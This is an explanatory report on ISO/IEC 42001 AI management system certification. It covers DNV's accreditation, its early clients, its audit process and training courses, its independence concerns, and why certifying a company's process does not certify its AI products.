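# DNV's ISO/IEC 42001 certification and AI audit services

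## What is ISO/IEC 42001, and what does accredited certification mean?

DNV is a Norwegian assurance company founded in 1864. It inspects, tests and audits ships, energy installations, products and organisations so that other people have grounds to trust them. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a presentation of DNV's work on AI, reports about 15,000 staff and about 100,000 customers. DNV's Business Assurance arm certifies management systems, which are the arrangements an organisation uses to run its quality control, information security or environmental work. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* page lists 80,000 customers and 90,000 certificates for this arm, across all the standards it covers. In December 2024 the Dutch Accreditation Council (Raad voor Accreditatie, or RvA) accredited DNV to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international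 standard for managing AI.

### A standard for organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC 42001, a 51-page standard, on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). According to the European edition of ISO (2023), CEN, the European standards committee, approved the text unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom had until September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard.

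ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like the better-known ISO 9001 on quality. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a working method for setting its own quality targets, checking its output against them and correcting faults. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same idea to AI. An AI management system (AIMS) consists of the policies, roles, processes and controls by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses; it is not software. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* page states that the standard covers an organisation's governance, not the details of particular AI applications. Both a laboratory that trains large models and an insurer that only buys a chatbot can seek certification.

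The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles in its other management system standards, so a company that already runs an information security system can extend it to cover AI. Under clause 4, on context, a firm that sells software for ranking job applications would determine its role (developer and provider), the laws and expectations that apply to it, and the boundary of its management system. The system can cover just one part of a larger company, in which case ISO (2023) uses "organization" to mean that part and "top management" to mean the people who run it. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and give named roles responsibility for carrying it out.

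Clause 6 covers planning and contains most of the requirements specific to AI. Clause 7, on support, covers money, skills, communication and records. Clause 8, on operation, requires the firm to carry out its plans, including the assessments described below. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires the firm to monitor its results, audit itself and report the findings to its managers. Clause 10, on improvement, requires it to correct failures and remove their causes. This cycle is known as Plan-Do-Check-Act.

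### Risks, impacts and controls

The firm in the example must first write down criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies the risks, estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, judges how likely they are where it can, and ranks them against the criteria. ISO also requires the method to be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

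A second exercise, the AI system impact assessment, is a formal, documented process for working out how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and societies, given its intended use and any misuse the firm could foresee. For ranking software, an obvious concern is that the program may mark some applicants down unfairly. These applicants are not the firm's customers and may never learn that the program exists, so a risk assessment centred on the business could miss the harm to them. The firm can use the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment.

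Next the firm chooses its controls, the measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard provides a reference list of 38 controls in nine groups, according to SureCloud, a software vendor. This matches the control titles in a crosswalk that NIST, the US standards agency, made between its AI risk framework and the standard's final draft. Nine of the 38 concern the life cycle of an AI system, from objectives and specifications through testing and deployment to monitoring and event logs. The others cover policy, roles, resources, impact assessment, data, information for users and outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers.

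An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares the controls it needs with the list to make sure it has overlooked nothing, then records in a Statement of Applicability which controls are necessary and why it included or left out each one. It may add controls of its own. It can exclude a control because the risk is low or because no outside rule requires it. Designated managers then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

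The control on the quality of data for AI systems shows how much the standard leaves to the organisation. ISO defines data quality as whether data meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". Our firm therefore decides how many mislabelled applications its training data may contain and how well the data must represent older applicants or women. It might tolerate one error in a hundred, while a competitor tolerates one in ten. Both could conform, as long as each based its requirements on its own risks and could show that its data met them.

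The standard lets each organisation set its own criteria because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a toy maker, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. The organisation must still take account of the law and the expectations of those its AI affects, and an auditor can challenge criteria that ignore them. Even so, two certificates against the same standard may represent very different levels of performance.

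### Who checks whom

ISO and the IEC write the standard, but neither issues certificates, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is misleading. ISO also forbids anyone to use its logo in connection with certification. Certificates come from certification bodies such as DNV, which are usually private companies. A certification body issues the certificate under its own name and, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, is responsible for it.

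A certificate means that the certification body's auditors have examined the organisation's management system, within a stated scope, and found enough evidence that it meets the requirements and works in practice. In its general rules for certification bodies, ISO (2015) acknowledges that an audit cannot guarantee full conformity because auditors see only a sample, and it makes the certified client responsible for continuing to conform.

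An accreditation body examines the certification body, and for DNV this is the RvA. Through accreditation, the RvA formally recognizes that DNV is competent and impartial enough to certify against a particular standard, so a certifier accredited for ISO 9001 is not automatically accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The RvA does not judge DNV's clients or their AI. Accreditation bodies belong to an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over the work of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. Its common framework lets a buyer in one country understand an accreditation from another.

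A certifier may also work without accreditation, auditing against the same text and issuing a certificate that looks much the same. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. A new certifier may be competent, but readers of its certificate must rely on the certifier's own assurance of that.

Accreditation matters because the organisation under audit chooses and pays its certification body, and ISO names this source of revenue as a potential threat to impartiality. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one. Accreditation adds oversight by a body with a different interest, although the client still pays the certifier. To find out whether a company's certificate is accredited, anyone can search IAF CertSearch, a global database, or ask the certification body or the accreditation body.

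### The general rules and the three-year cycle

Accreditation bodies check certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, the basic standard for certifying every kind of management system. It covers how a certification body handles conflicts of interest, picks its auditors, runs audits and makes certification decisions.

A first certification takes two audits, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an accreditation body. At stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents, settle the scope and judge whether the organisation is ready for stage 2, including whether it has begun internal audits. At stage 2, they test whether the system works in practice by interviewing staff, watching processes and going through records. If the organisation does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. They may not suggest the cause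 or the remedy, because they would then be auditing their own advice at the next visit.

ISO classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not, though several minor ones on the same point can add up to a major one. The organisation must correct every major nonconformity before it can be certified, but needs only a plan for correcting minor ones. If the certification body cannot confirm within six months of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been corrected, it must repeat stage 2 before anyone can recommend certification. The people who make the final certification decision must not have carried out the audit.

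The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit within twelve months of the decision and another in the second year. In the third year, it carries out a recertification audit before the certificate expires, and the cycle begins again. Between audits, the organisation has to rely on its own monitoring, which is a heavier burden for AI than for most subjects because a developer may replace a model several times in a year.

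Auditors consider whether the management system enables the organisation to meet its legal obligations, but as IAS notes, a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

The general rules would let a certification body decide for itself what an AI auditor needs to know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, narrows that discretion. It came seven months after the RvA accredited DNV.

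Its most concrete demands concern people. Under ISO (2025), each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years in a full-time IT or data-protection job, and a minimum of one year's work connected with AI
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- recent audit practice: ten audit days or three full management system audits within the past five years

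One year of AI-related work is a low bar for someone who may have to question the developers of a complicated model. The standard partly compensates by setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. Together, its members must understand the relevant techniques and business, such as image recognition or fraud detection, and know all the controls in Annex A. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had any when the standard appeared, ISO lets team leaders count three information security audits instead during a transition period that runs to the end of 2027.

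Audit time is the other main addition. It matters commercially because certifiers compete on price and shorter audits cost less. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires each certification body to have a documented procedure for calculating audit time, based on factors such as the client's complexity, sites, outsourcing and product risks. IAS adds that hours worked by technical experts, interpreters and trainees do not count towards the total. ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on audit time for AI management systems, followed by worked examples, so certifiers no longer rely entirely on their own procedures.

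The 2025 standard is also stricter about independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits under any name. It may teach public courses if the material is generic. It may not outsource the certification work.

Before the audit begins, ISO requires the certification body to ask the client which information auditors will not be able to see, such as source code or raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the management system properly without that information. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. A company may therefore be certified after an audit in which nobody from outside looked at its code or data, provided the certification body decided that the audit did not require them.

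The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so that a customer can ask for that version and see which controls the organisation left out. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise the organisation to label its products, processes or services as certified.

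## When was DNV accredited, and whom has it certified?

SamCert, a small Swedish consultancy that helps other companies obtain ISO certificates, signed a contract with DNV for ISO/IEC 42001 certification in 2024. It was the first DNV customer worldwide to start the process. Its chief executive, Ann-Sofie Gustafsson, came across the standard while writing about AI for the firm's website. She ordered a copy, decided that her company could meet it and looked for a certification body. According to SamCert's *West Swedish Company Pioneer*, she was surprised to learn that no other business in Sweden had signed a contract for it.

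### Three days in Strömstad

According to SamCert, DNV had only one approved AI auditor in the world at the time, Anil Makhija, who lived in New Delhi. SamCert completed the stage 1 audit remotely. For stage 2, Makhija travelled 24 hours to the company in Strömstad and spent three days there, starting with a review of the AI management system. On the last day he interviewed Gustafsson's staff about how they were applying the firm's new principles and procedures for using AI. SamCert then heard that it had met the requirements.

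Gustafsson's own account, in SamCert's *When Two Worlds Meet*, is more a customer's fond memory than a record of an audit. She describes a walk by the harbour and a group photograph at the best hotel in town, but doesn't mention any AI system that Makhija examined or any fault he found. She also writes that he came partly "to contribute to our development" and that the two of them found a common way to interpret the new requirements. Some of that is unavoidable in a standard's first year. But auditors may not advise their clients, and it is unclear from her account how much he was testing her interpretation of the standard and how much they were working it out together.

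Because DNV was short of auditors and Makhija could not approve his own audit, the person at DNV who signed off on SamCert's certificate was probably not an approved AI auditor.

### December 2024

DNV (2024) announced its RvA accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 on 16 December 2024. The same day, Cognizant (2024), a large American IT services company, announced that it held an accredited certificate from DNV. DNV called Cognizant its first customer to achieve accredited certification. BSI (2024), a British certification company that competes with DNV, had announced its own RvA accreditation for the standard on 9 December. It named KPMG Australia, which had obtained its certificate in November, as its first certified client.

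DNV must have done most of its audit work at Cognizant before it made its accreditation public. SamCert had started before Cognizant but was certified after it, on 18 December, exactly a year after the standard came out. Its board collected the certificate at a ceremony at DNV's headquarters in Høvik, outside Oslo. SamCert mentioned DNV's accreditation in its announcement but did not call its own certificate accredited.

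### First of what?

Nearly every company here claims to be first at something, but most of these claims are true only with a qualifier that tends to be left out of the headline.

Other organizations were certified before Cognizant and SamCert. Emirates Health Services obtained a certificate in April 2024 from LRQA, another certification body, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification training* (2025). LRQA calls it one of the first. In August 2024 the Korean Standards Association certified Samsung SDS, a Korean IT services company, for three generative AI services: FabriX, Brity Copilot and Brity Automation. At an Italian security conference in June 2026, Ilaria Savini, who develops DNV's IT business in Italy, listed Cognizant's certificate as the world's first (*Cyber security e AI*, 2026), although Emirates Health Services had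 obtained its certificate about eight months before Cognizant.

Cognizant was also not the first company with an accredited certificate, although it claims to be in the headline of its press release. Schellman (2024), an American certification body, announced on 24 September that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited it for the standard. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name Schellman as the certifier. Further down in the release, Cognizant claims only to be the first global IT services company with accredited certification. That may well be right, but it depends on counting AWS as a cloud provider and not as an IT services company. It also depends on whether Samsung SDS's certificate was accredited, which Samsung SDS did not mention when it announced the certificate.

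The regional claims have the same weakness. SamCert claims the first certificate in Europe in its headline, but in the text it also describes the company as the first *DNV customer* in Europe to receive one. DNV likewise announced the first certificate in the Netherlands in its headline about Metyis, a consulting and technology firm with roots in Amsterdam, but described the firm in the text as DNV's first client there to be certified. DNV's manager for the Benelux countries went further and called Metyis the first organisation certified against the standard, which cannot be right.

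DNV's claims about its own customers deserve the most trust, since DNV knows whom it has certified. DNV says HONOR was the first company it certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in Greater China, and in 2026 it announced that Tundra Technical Solutions was its first in Canada. In October 2026 it reported its first AI management certificate in Japan, for LRM Inc. These claims show DNV's expansion from country to country, but not whether its clients were certified before competitors that used another certifier.

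### The clients

Most of the publicly named clients sell IT services or advice. Besides Cognizant, SamCert and Metyis, they include Prodapt, an engineering and consulting firm certified in Chennai (DNV, 2026), and the Norwegian IT company Itera (Itera, 2026). DNV also certified the AI developer Almawave (DNV, *Responsible AI*, 2025) and, ten months later, its Italian parent company, Almaviva (Almaviva, *Safe and Responsible AI*, 2026). Clients also include HONOR, which makes phones and tablets, and Tundra, which recruits skilled workers for other companies.

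The table gives the date of each announcement, except for SamCert, where it gives the date of the certificate. HONOR's date comes from DNV's *Business Assurance news*. A dash marks a detail missing from the announcement or news item.

| Client | Country | Date | Certificate scope, as announced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | United States | 16 December 2024 | Its AI management system; no products named | Cognizant |
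| SamCert | Sweden | 18 December 2024 | Its AI management system; no products named | SamCert |
| HONOR | China | 27 March 2025 | Five applications with AI functions on its operating system, MagicOS | DNV |
| Almawave | Italy | 1 July 2025 | Development, production and delivery of its AIWave platform | DNV |
| Metyis | Netherlands | – | – | DNV |
| Prodapt | India | 27 January 2026 | AI "across its operations and solutions" | DNV |
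| Almaviva | Italy | 11 May 2026 | Provision of AI and machine learning solutions that support business processes, aimed at improving the software life cycle | Almaviva |
| Itera | Norway | 26 May 2026 | – | Itera |
| Tundra | Canada | 2026 | – | DNV |
| LRM | Japan | 12 October 2026 | – | DNV |

None of the ten develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almawave comes closest, with a family of generative models called Velvet. Its chief executive, Valeria Sandei, said the certification covers Velvet, but DNV names only the AIWave platform in its description of the scope. Both statements can be true if Almawave manages Velvet as part of the platform. A customer who wants to use the models separately would still need to check whether the certificate covers them.

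Only HONOR, Almawave and Almaviva say publicly, with any precision, what their certificates cover. HONOR has more than 14,000 employees and an entire operating system, but its certificate covers only five applications. DNV does not name them, so a phone buyer cannot tell from the announcement whether a particular feature is covered. The announcements for the other seven clients do not distinguish certified activities from uncertified ones.

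### A very small part of DNV's business

By 23 June 2026, DNV had issued 46 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates worldwide, six of them in Italy, according to Savini. This averages about two and a half a month since the accreditation. DNV counts 90,000 certificates across all standards, so AI management accounts for roughly one in 2,000. The table includes at most nine of the 46, because LRM received its certificate later. The public list is a sample of clients that wanted publicity.

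DNV's share of the market is harder to establish. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source of worldwide totals, but Global STD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among its sixteen standards, although it includes one with only 26 certificates. It lists about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, on quality, and nearly 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. The security standard is the more useful comparison, since many of the same IT companies buy certificates for both it and ISO/IEC 42001. By that measure, DNV's 46 certificates look like the start of a market, and a slow one given how many companies now sell products that use AI.

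### Why companies pay for it

The clients mostly cited their customers when explaining why they sought certification. Cognizant's chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, said that businesses want partners who share their values and sustainability goals. Metyis spoke of reinforcing its clients' trust. Tundra, which recruits people for AI projects, wanted independent confirmation of how it manages that work. For SamCert, the certificate is also a qualification for its trade. Gustafsson said the firm can help others get certified because it has been through the process itself.

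Itera gives the most concrete reasons for seeking certification. About half of its projects already included AI and all its employees used AI tools, so it wanted a common framework for this work. Before the audit, it compared its practices with the standard and introduced new processes and controls. Itera was more explicit about the commercial reasons in a later stock exchange announcement. It expects its five ISO certifications to make it eligible for more public tenders and to simplify sales, and it says buyers increasingly demand certified suppliers.

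These accounts are press releases, which companies do not issue about certificates they regret. Itera's preparations and an AI committee at Almaviva suggest that companies can make real changes to how they organise their work when they adopt the standard or plan to meet it. No client describes altering or withdrawing an AI system because of the audit. The commercial motive is easier to document, and DNV shares it. When Almawave received its certificate, a DNV director promised "a tangible competitive advantage".

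The market's growth may depend on a few very large buyers. In an interview for the shipping industry, ICS Leadership Insights' *Barbara Frencia* (2025), Frencia, the head of DNV's Business Assurance arm, said that DNV was considering whether big technology firms would require their suppliers to have the certificate, which could make it a "ticket-to-trade". Although she has an obvious interest in that outcome, both at DNV and as chair of IIOA, an association for the assurance industry, the idea is not far-fetched.

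A year later, this had partly come true at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *SSPA*, suppliers that handle personal or confidential data for Microsoft, or use AI systems in their work for it, must join a compliance programme. New suppliers cannot start work until they have completed the programme's checks. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier that provides AI systems to produce independent evidence that it meets the programme's AI requirements. The supplier can hire an assessor to check it against those requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new purchases from suppliers that have not complied.

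So Microsoft requires outside assurance from its suppliers, but they can get it without ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate's one advantage over the assessment is that a supplier can also show it to other customers, so a company that sells AI only to Microsoft has less reason to build a management system to get certified.

When Microsoft buys cloud software, it requires the supplier's information security certificate to cover the service in question. The guide doesn't require this of the AI certificate, even though the scopes in the table show how narrow one can be.

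### Is the accreditation still in force?

The RvA accredits DNV's Dutch subsidiary, DNV Business Assurance B.V. in Barendrecht, under registration number C 024. It first granted the accreditation on 25 February 1989, long before the AI standard existed. The RvA's declaration covers management system certification in general, and an annex lists the specific activities.

That declaration was valid until 1 September 2026. DNV has since announced more ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including LRM's, but an announcement doesn't prove accreditation. A buyer who needs an accredited certificate should check C 024 in the RvA's register to confirm that the RvA has renewed the accreditation and that the current annex lists ISO/IEC 42001.

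UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, issued its *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for DNV's British subsidiary on 30 October. It includes quality, information security and several other kinds of management system, but not AI. BSI (2026) announced that by March 2026 it held ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations from the RvA, UKAS and ANAB. Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, so this does not make BSI's audits better, but some customers prefer an accreditation body they know from their own country.

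DNV was accredited, and certified Cognizant and SamCert, before ISO/IEC 42006 set out the final requirements specific to AI audits. By June 2026 Savini was calling ISO/IEC 42006 extremely important for DNV. She explained that the complexity of an AI audit depends on different parameters from those used for other standards, and that lead auditors often discover things at the client's that nobody mentioned when the contract was drawn up.

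## How does DNV audit an AI management system, and what training does it sell?

The client does most of the work of getting certified before DNV's certification audit. DNV's *The 8 steps to certification* lists that audit last. Before it, the client buys the standard, gets top management's support, chooses a certification body, looks for gaps, trains its staff, builds the AI management system and audits it internally.

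### Before the audit

A client can start with DNV's online self-assessment, which compares the client's current practices with the standard. The client can also ask for a gap analysis, which DNV describes as a preliminary evaluation by the certification body. Both are optional, but DNV expects the client to complete an internal audit and a management review before the certification audit.

In its application, the client describes its activities, sites and staff, and says whether a consultant helped it build the system. DNV then works out how long the audit will take. At the Italian security conference in June 2026, Savini said that the client's role changes everything, above all the audit time. Auditors have training data, tests and design decisions to examine at a developer, but far less at a company that only uses a bought chatbot. The audit time also depends on the controls, including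 any that the client has added to the standard's list.

The kind of AI also affects the audit. Savini distinguished systems that do one task and are then switched off, systems that run indefinitely, and systems that improve over time. The last kind is the hardest to audit, because a system that an auditor examines in January may behave differently in June.

### Where clients go wrong

Two problems are most common at stage 1, the check of readiness and documents. One is that clients treat AI risk as information-security risk. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, a company typically lists its information and equipment and asks what could happen to them. For AI, Savini said, it should start from its objectives for the AI. The other problem is that clients have not developed their impact assessment, risk assessment and risk treatment as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Some impact assessments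 cover only human rights and are not connected to the client's risk management.

DNV tells companies that an existing ISO/IEC 27001 system will probably make ISO/IEC 42001 easier to implement. That is plausible for document control and internal audits, which work in much the same way under both standards. But Savini's account suggests that these companies may also carry over the wrong idea of risk.

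At stage 2, when auditors check that the management system works in practice, clients often fail to link impacts and risks to the AI life cycle. An AI system's risks differ between training and use, and depend on its purpose, so one general list isn't enough. Many clients also lack good validation metrics, which show whether a system is fit for its intended use. Savini recommended ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI, for this. She gave no counts for these problems, and DNV had issued 46 certificates at the time, so it didn't have many audits to generalise from.

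### An invented example: the CV-screening firm

Suppose a firm of 60 people sells a tool that scores CVs, and employers interview the highest-scoring applicants. The firm and all its figures are invented.

At stage 1, the auditor asks for the scope of the management system, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the Statement of Applicability, and the results of the internal audit and management review. The risk assessment lists stolen CVs, a server failure and a lost laptop, but omits the risk that the tool might reject good applicants because they are over 50 or took time off to raise children. The auditor reports this omission as a concern that could become a nonconformity at stage 2, and the firm redoes the assessment.

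The firm's impact assessment could cover the areas that *ISO/IEC 42001 e l’arte di gestire l’AI* (Savini, 2024) takes from the standard's guidance, including fairness, transparency, privacy, accessibility, financial consequences and human rights. The guidance also recommends consulting experts and users where necessary, so the firm might talk to recruiters or to applicants with disabilities.

At stage 2, the auditor picks a version of the tool and follows it through the records. She checks where the training CVs came from, what quality the firm required of them, how it tested the tool, who approved the release, and what the logs and complaints have shown since. The firm's own rule is that the tool must shortlist each sex at no less than 80% of the rate for the other. In tests, version 2 shortlisted 25% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 83%, so the firm released it. In May the firm retrained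 the tool on new data and released version 3. The auditor asks for that version's test report and learns that none exists.

This is a nonconformity, because the firm skipped its own procedure and cannot show that it validated the new version. It would probably be minor if the firm had missed a single test. If nobody had tested the last four versions, it would probably be major, since the firm would no longer have a working way to catch unfair results. The firm would then have to test the current version, find out why it released versions without testing them, and change its process before DNV could certify it.

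A bad test result is not in itself a nonconformity. If version 3 had shortlisted 21% of women and 30% of men, the ratio would have been 70%, below the firm's limit. The management system would still have worked as intended if the firm had held that version back.

The auditor probably would not run the model herself. Auditors working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 rely on interviews, observation and records, so she might ask a developer to repeat the test of version 2 while she watches, to see whether the result matches the report. She would not normally bring her own CVs and measure how the tool treats them, because that would test the product, which the certificate does not cover.

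She still needs to know enough to judge the firm's test. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team as a whole to understand bias, data quality, algorithms and software development. A team with that knowledge should notice if the firm tested the tool on only forty CVs, or only on applicants for one kind of job.

Savini went further and said that the audit mainly examines the AI systems inside the management system, not the management system itself. In practice this probably means that auditors should trace real AI systems through the records, as in the example, instead of reading policies, but the audit still doesn't test those systems.

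After stage 2, someone outside the audit team reviews the report. ISO sets the same entry requirements for this reviewer as for the auditors, including work experience with AI. The person who makes the final decision may know less about AI, as long as someone else did the review. After certification, the surveillance audits would let DNV check that the firm had kept its promises and tested its newer versions.

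### What DNV's own method and tools add

DNV uses Risk Based Certification for its management system audits. According to DNV's *Risk Based Certification™*, the client and the auditor agree before the audit on Focus Areas, usually one to three topics that are critical to the client's business. The auditor checks the system against the standard and assesses how well it supports these topics, then reports the strengths and weaknesses at the closing meeting and in the audit report.

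DNV says this adds no cost or time. But covering more topics in the same number of hours leaves the auditor less time for others, unless she would have examined the added topics anyway. If the CV-screening firm chose the testing of its tool, she would have examined almost all of that already, and the method would add little more than extra comments in the report. She would spend part of her time on a subject that matters to the firm but not to the applicants it rejects if the firm chose customer retention instead.

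Clients choose their Focus Areas in Boost My Audit, an online tool that lists more than 200, each with a checklist. DNV's *Added value auditing & digital journey* recommends using the checklists for internal audits and to prepare for DNV's own audit, so a client can see some of the questions in advance. This is a limited problem, because anyone can buy the standard and read the requirements, and a year of test reports is hard to produce shortly before an audit.

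The other main tool, Lumina, is a dashboard built on findings from DNV's past audits. Clients can see which clauses of a standard companies most often fail, look up common corrective actions and compare themselves with others in their industry. DNV's *Lumina™* reports more than 3 million findings from 70,000 customers, with 350,000 added each year. Very few of these findings can concern AI, because DNV has certified so few AI management systems. The CV-screening firm could probably learn a good deal from Lumina about weak internal audits, a problem under every standard, but little about validation metrics.

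### The courses

DNV's shortest course, the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Requirements eLearning course*, takes half a day online at the participant's own pace. It explains what an AI management system is and how its requirements differ from those for quality and information security. DNV aims it at managers in almost any department, from legal to marketing.

DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Foundation Course* lasts two days. It covers the basics of AI and the standard, and participants learn to identify the relevant processes in an organisation and draw up a personal action plan. The *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System AIMS Internal Auditor Course* teaches people to plan, carry out and report internal audits of their employer's system. It lasts three days and is available online or in a classroom.

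The most advanced course is DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Auditor/Lead Auditor Training*. It prepares people to audit their own organisation, a supplier or a certification body's client. DNV expects them to know the standard already and does not state the course's length. Lead auditors in information security can instead take the three-day *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System Lead Auditor Conversion Course*. They must have completed a five-day ISO/IEC 27001 course and the AI foundation course.

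An information security auditor can complete DNV's lead auditor training for AI in five days, two for the foundation course and three for the conversion course. The training alone doesn't qualify anyone to audit for a certification body, because ISO also requires work experience and audit practice. But the route is a little worrying, because if clients with a background in information security tend to misunderstand AI risk, as Savini said, auditors with the same background may do so too.

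DNV's pages for both lead auditor courses still refer to the 2023 draft of ISO/IEC 42006, not the final standard. A buyer should ask whether DNV has updated the course material.

DNV does not publish prices on its course pages, and its UK *Digital Training Catalogue* (2026) directs readers to a quotation form. For comparison, BSI's five-day online *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor* course costs €1,995 plus VAT.

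### Other AI services for organisations

DNV also sells an *AI vendor capability assessment*, an audit separate from ISO/IEC 42001 that uses interviews and documents to assess how well a company can develop and operate trustworthy AI. DNV calls it an independent third-party audit, but also promises, before seeing the results, that it will help the customer position itself as a leader in AI.

DNV mainly offers guidance on the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Agrell's *Lessons from applying the EU AI Act to an industrial application* describes a trial in which DNV applied the law to an industrial AI system, partly to show that it could guide customers' compliance. DNV's *The EU AI Act and Your Company* recommends building a separate case for each AI system and offers DNV-RP-0671, the company's recommended practice for assuring AI systems, to help find the relevant requirements and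 collect evidence. DNV also offers to help companies build an AI strategy in *We help you succeed on your journey towards responsible and trustworthy AI*. None of these is an audit that certifies compliance with the Act.

### Can DNV be independent of clients who pay it?

DNV can sell the same company training, a gap analysis and the audit, a conflict it acknowledges. It writes that as a certification body "we cannot help you implement your management system", but in the next sentence it offers digital tools, services and training "to aid you along the way".

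ISO allows a certification body to check before the audit whether a client is ready. During the audit, the body may point out opportunities for improvement, as long as it does not recommend a specific solution. It may not carry out a preliminary activity that amounts to an audit or use one to shorten the real audit.

DNV's gap analysis comes close to this limit. DNV says the analysis is meant to find nonconformities so that the client can correct them before the official process begins, which sounds more like a practice audit than a readiness check. In-house training raises a similar problem. ISO's exemption for generic public courses does not cover in-house or client-specific ones, and DNV offers to teach all its public courses in-house and to tailor them. A trainer who adapted a course to the CV-screening tool could easily end up advising the firm on its impact assessment.

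This does not show that DNV breaks the rules, because it may refuse to sell tailored courses to companies it certifies and may keep its gap analyses narrower than the description suggests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also recognises a waiting period of at least two years as a safeguard when a company related to the certification body has advised the client. A company that wants DNV's certificate should first ask which other DNV services it would have to do without.

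A certifier that sold only audits would still depend on clients who choose and pay it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a two-year system in which the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, while the rest continued to do both.

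Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were often above it. About 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, and auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

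DNV's clients choose and pay their auditor, as the factories did under the old system. But a factory caught over the limit risked punishment by the regulator, whereas a company with a nonconformity can usually correct it and still get its certificate. DNV's auditors therefore have less reason to hide a problem. They are more likely to be tempted to call a major nonconformity minor, or to accept a thin impact assessment. DNV also risks damaging a very large certification business if it becomes known for lenient audits.

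However, a lenient auditor is much harder to catch in DNV's case, because whether an impact assessment is good enough is a matter of judgement, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney and show that the first report was false. The closest equivalent to the repeated measurements in Gujarat is accreditation, which DNV's *What is accreditation?* calls the authorities' way of "auditing the auditors". Accreditation bodies review files and watch some audits, but auditors know when someone is watching, and the client still chooses its auditor.

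The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much repeated checks would achieve without random assignment and central payment. Its 29% figure also does not estimate how often DNV's auditors are too lenient. The number of applicants who fail or give up before certification would be more useful, but DNV does not give it on its ISO/IEC 42001 service page.

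## Does a certificate show that an AI system is safe?

Even a strict and fully independent auditor certifies how a company manages its AI, not the AI itself. DNV's white paper *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* explains why DNV thinks this kind of certification is worth doing.

### The case for certifying the process

DNV argues that nobody can predict every outcome of an AI system at the design stage, so a company needs routines for checking how its AI performs and correcting what goes wrong. The CV-screening tool in the invented example might pass every test before release, then score nurses badly because its training data came mostly from office workers. A firm could catch this within weeks if it logs results, reads complaints and has given someone the authority to withdraw a version, but otherwise it might never notice.

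Good management also has an advantage over product testing that DNV could emphasize more. A test result applies to one version of a tool, so a firm that retrains its tool four times a year will soon have an outdated result, while a good testing routine can be reused on the next version.

DNV places management systems in the lower part of a "pyramid of assurance". The organisation's basic infrastructure is at the bottom, and the management systems for quality, security and AI govern how the organisation uses it. This description is more modest than most of the marketing around the certificate, because it means a buyer still needs evidence about the product at the top of the pyramid.

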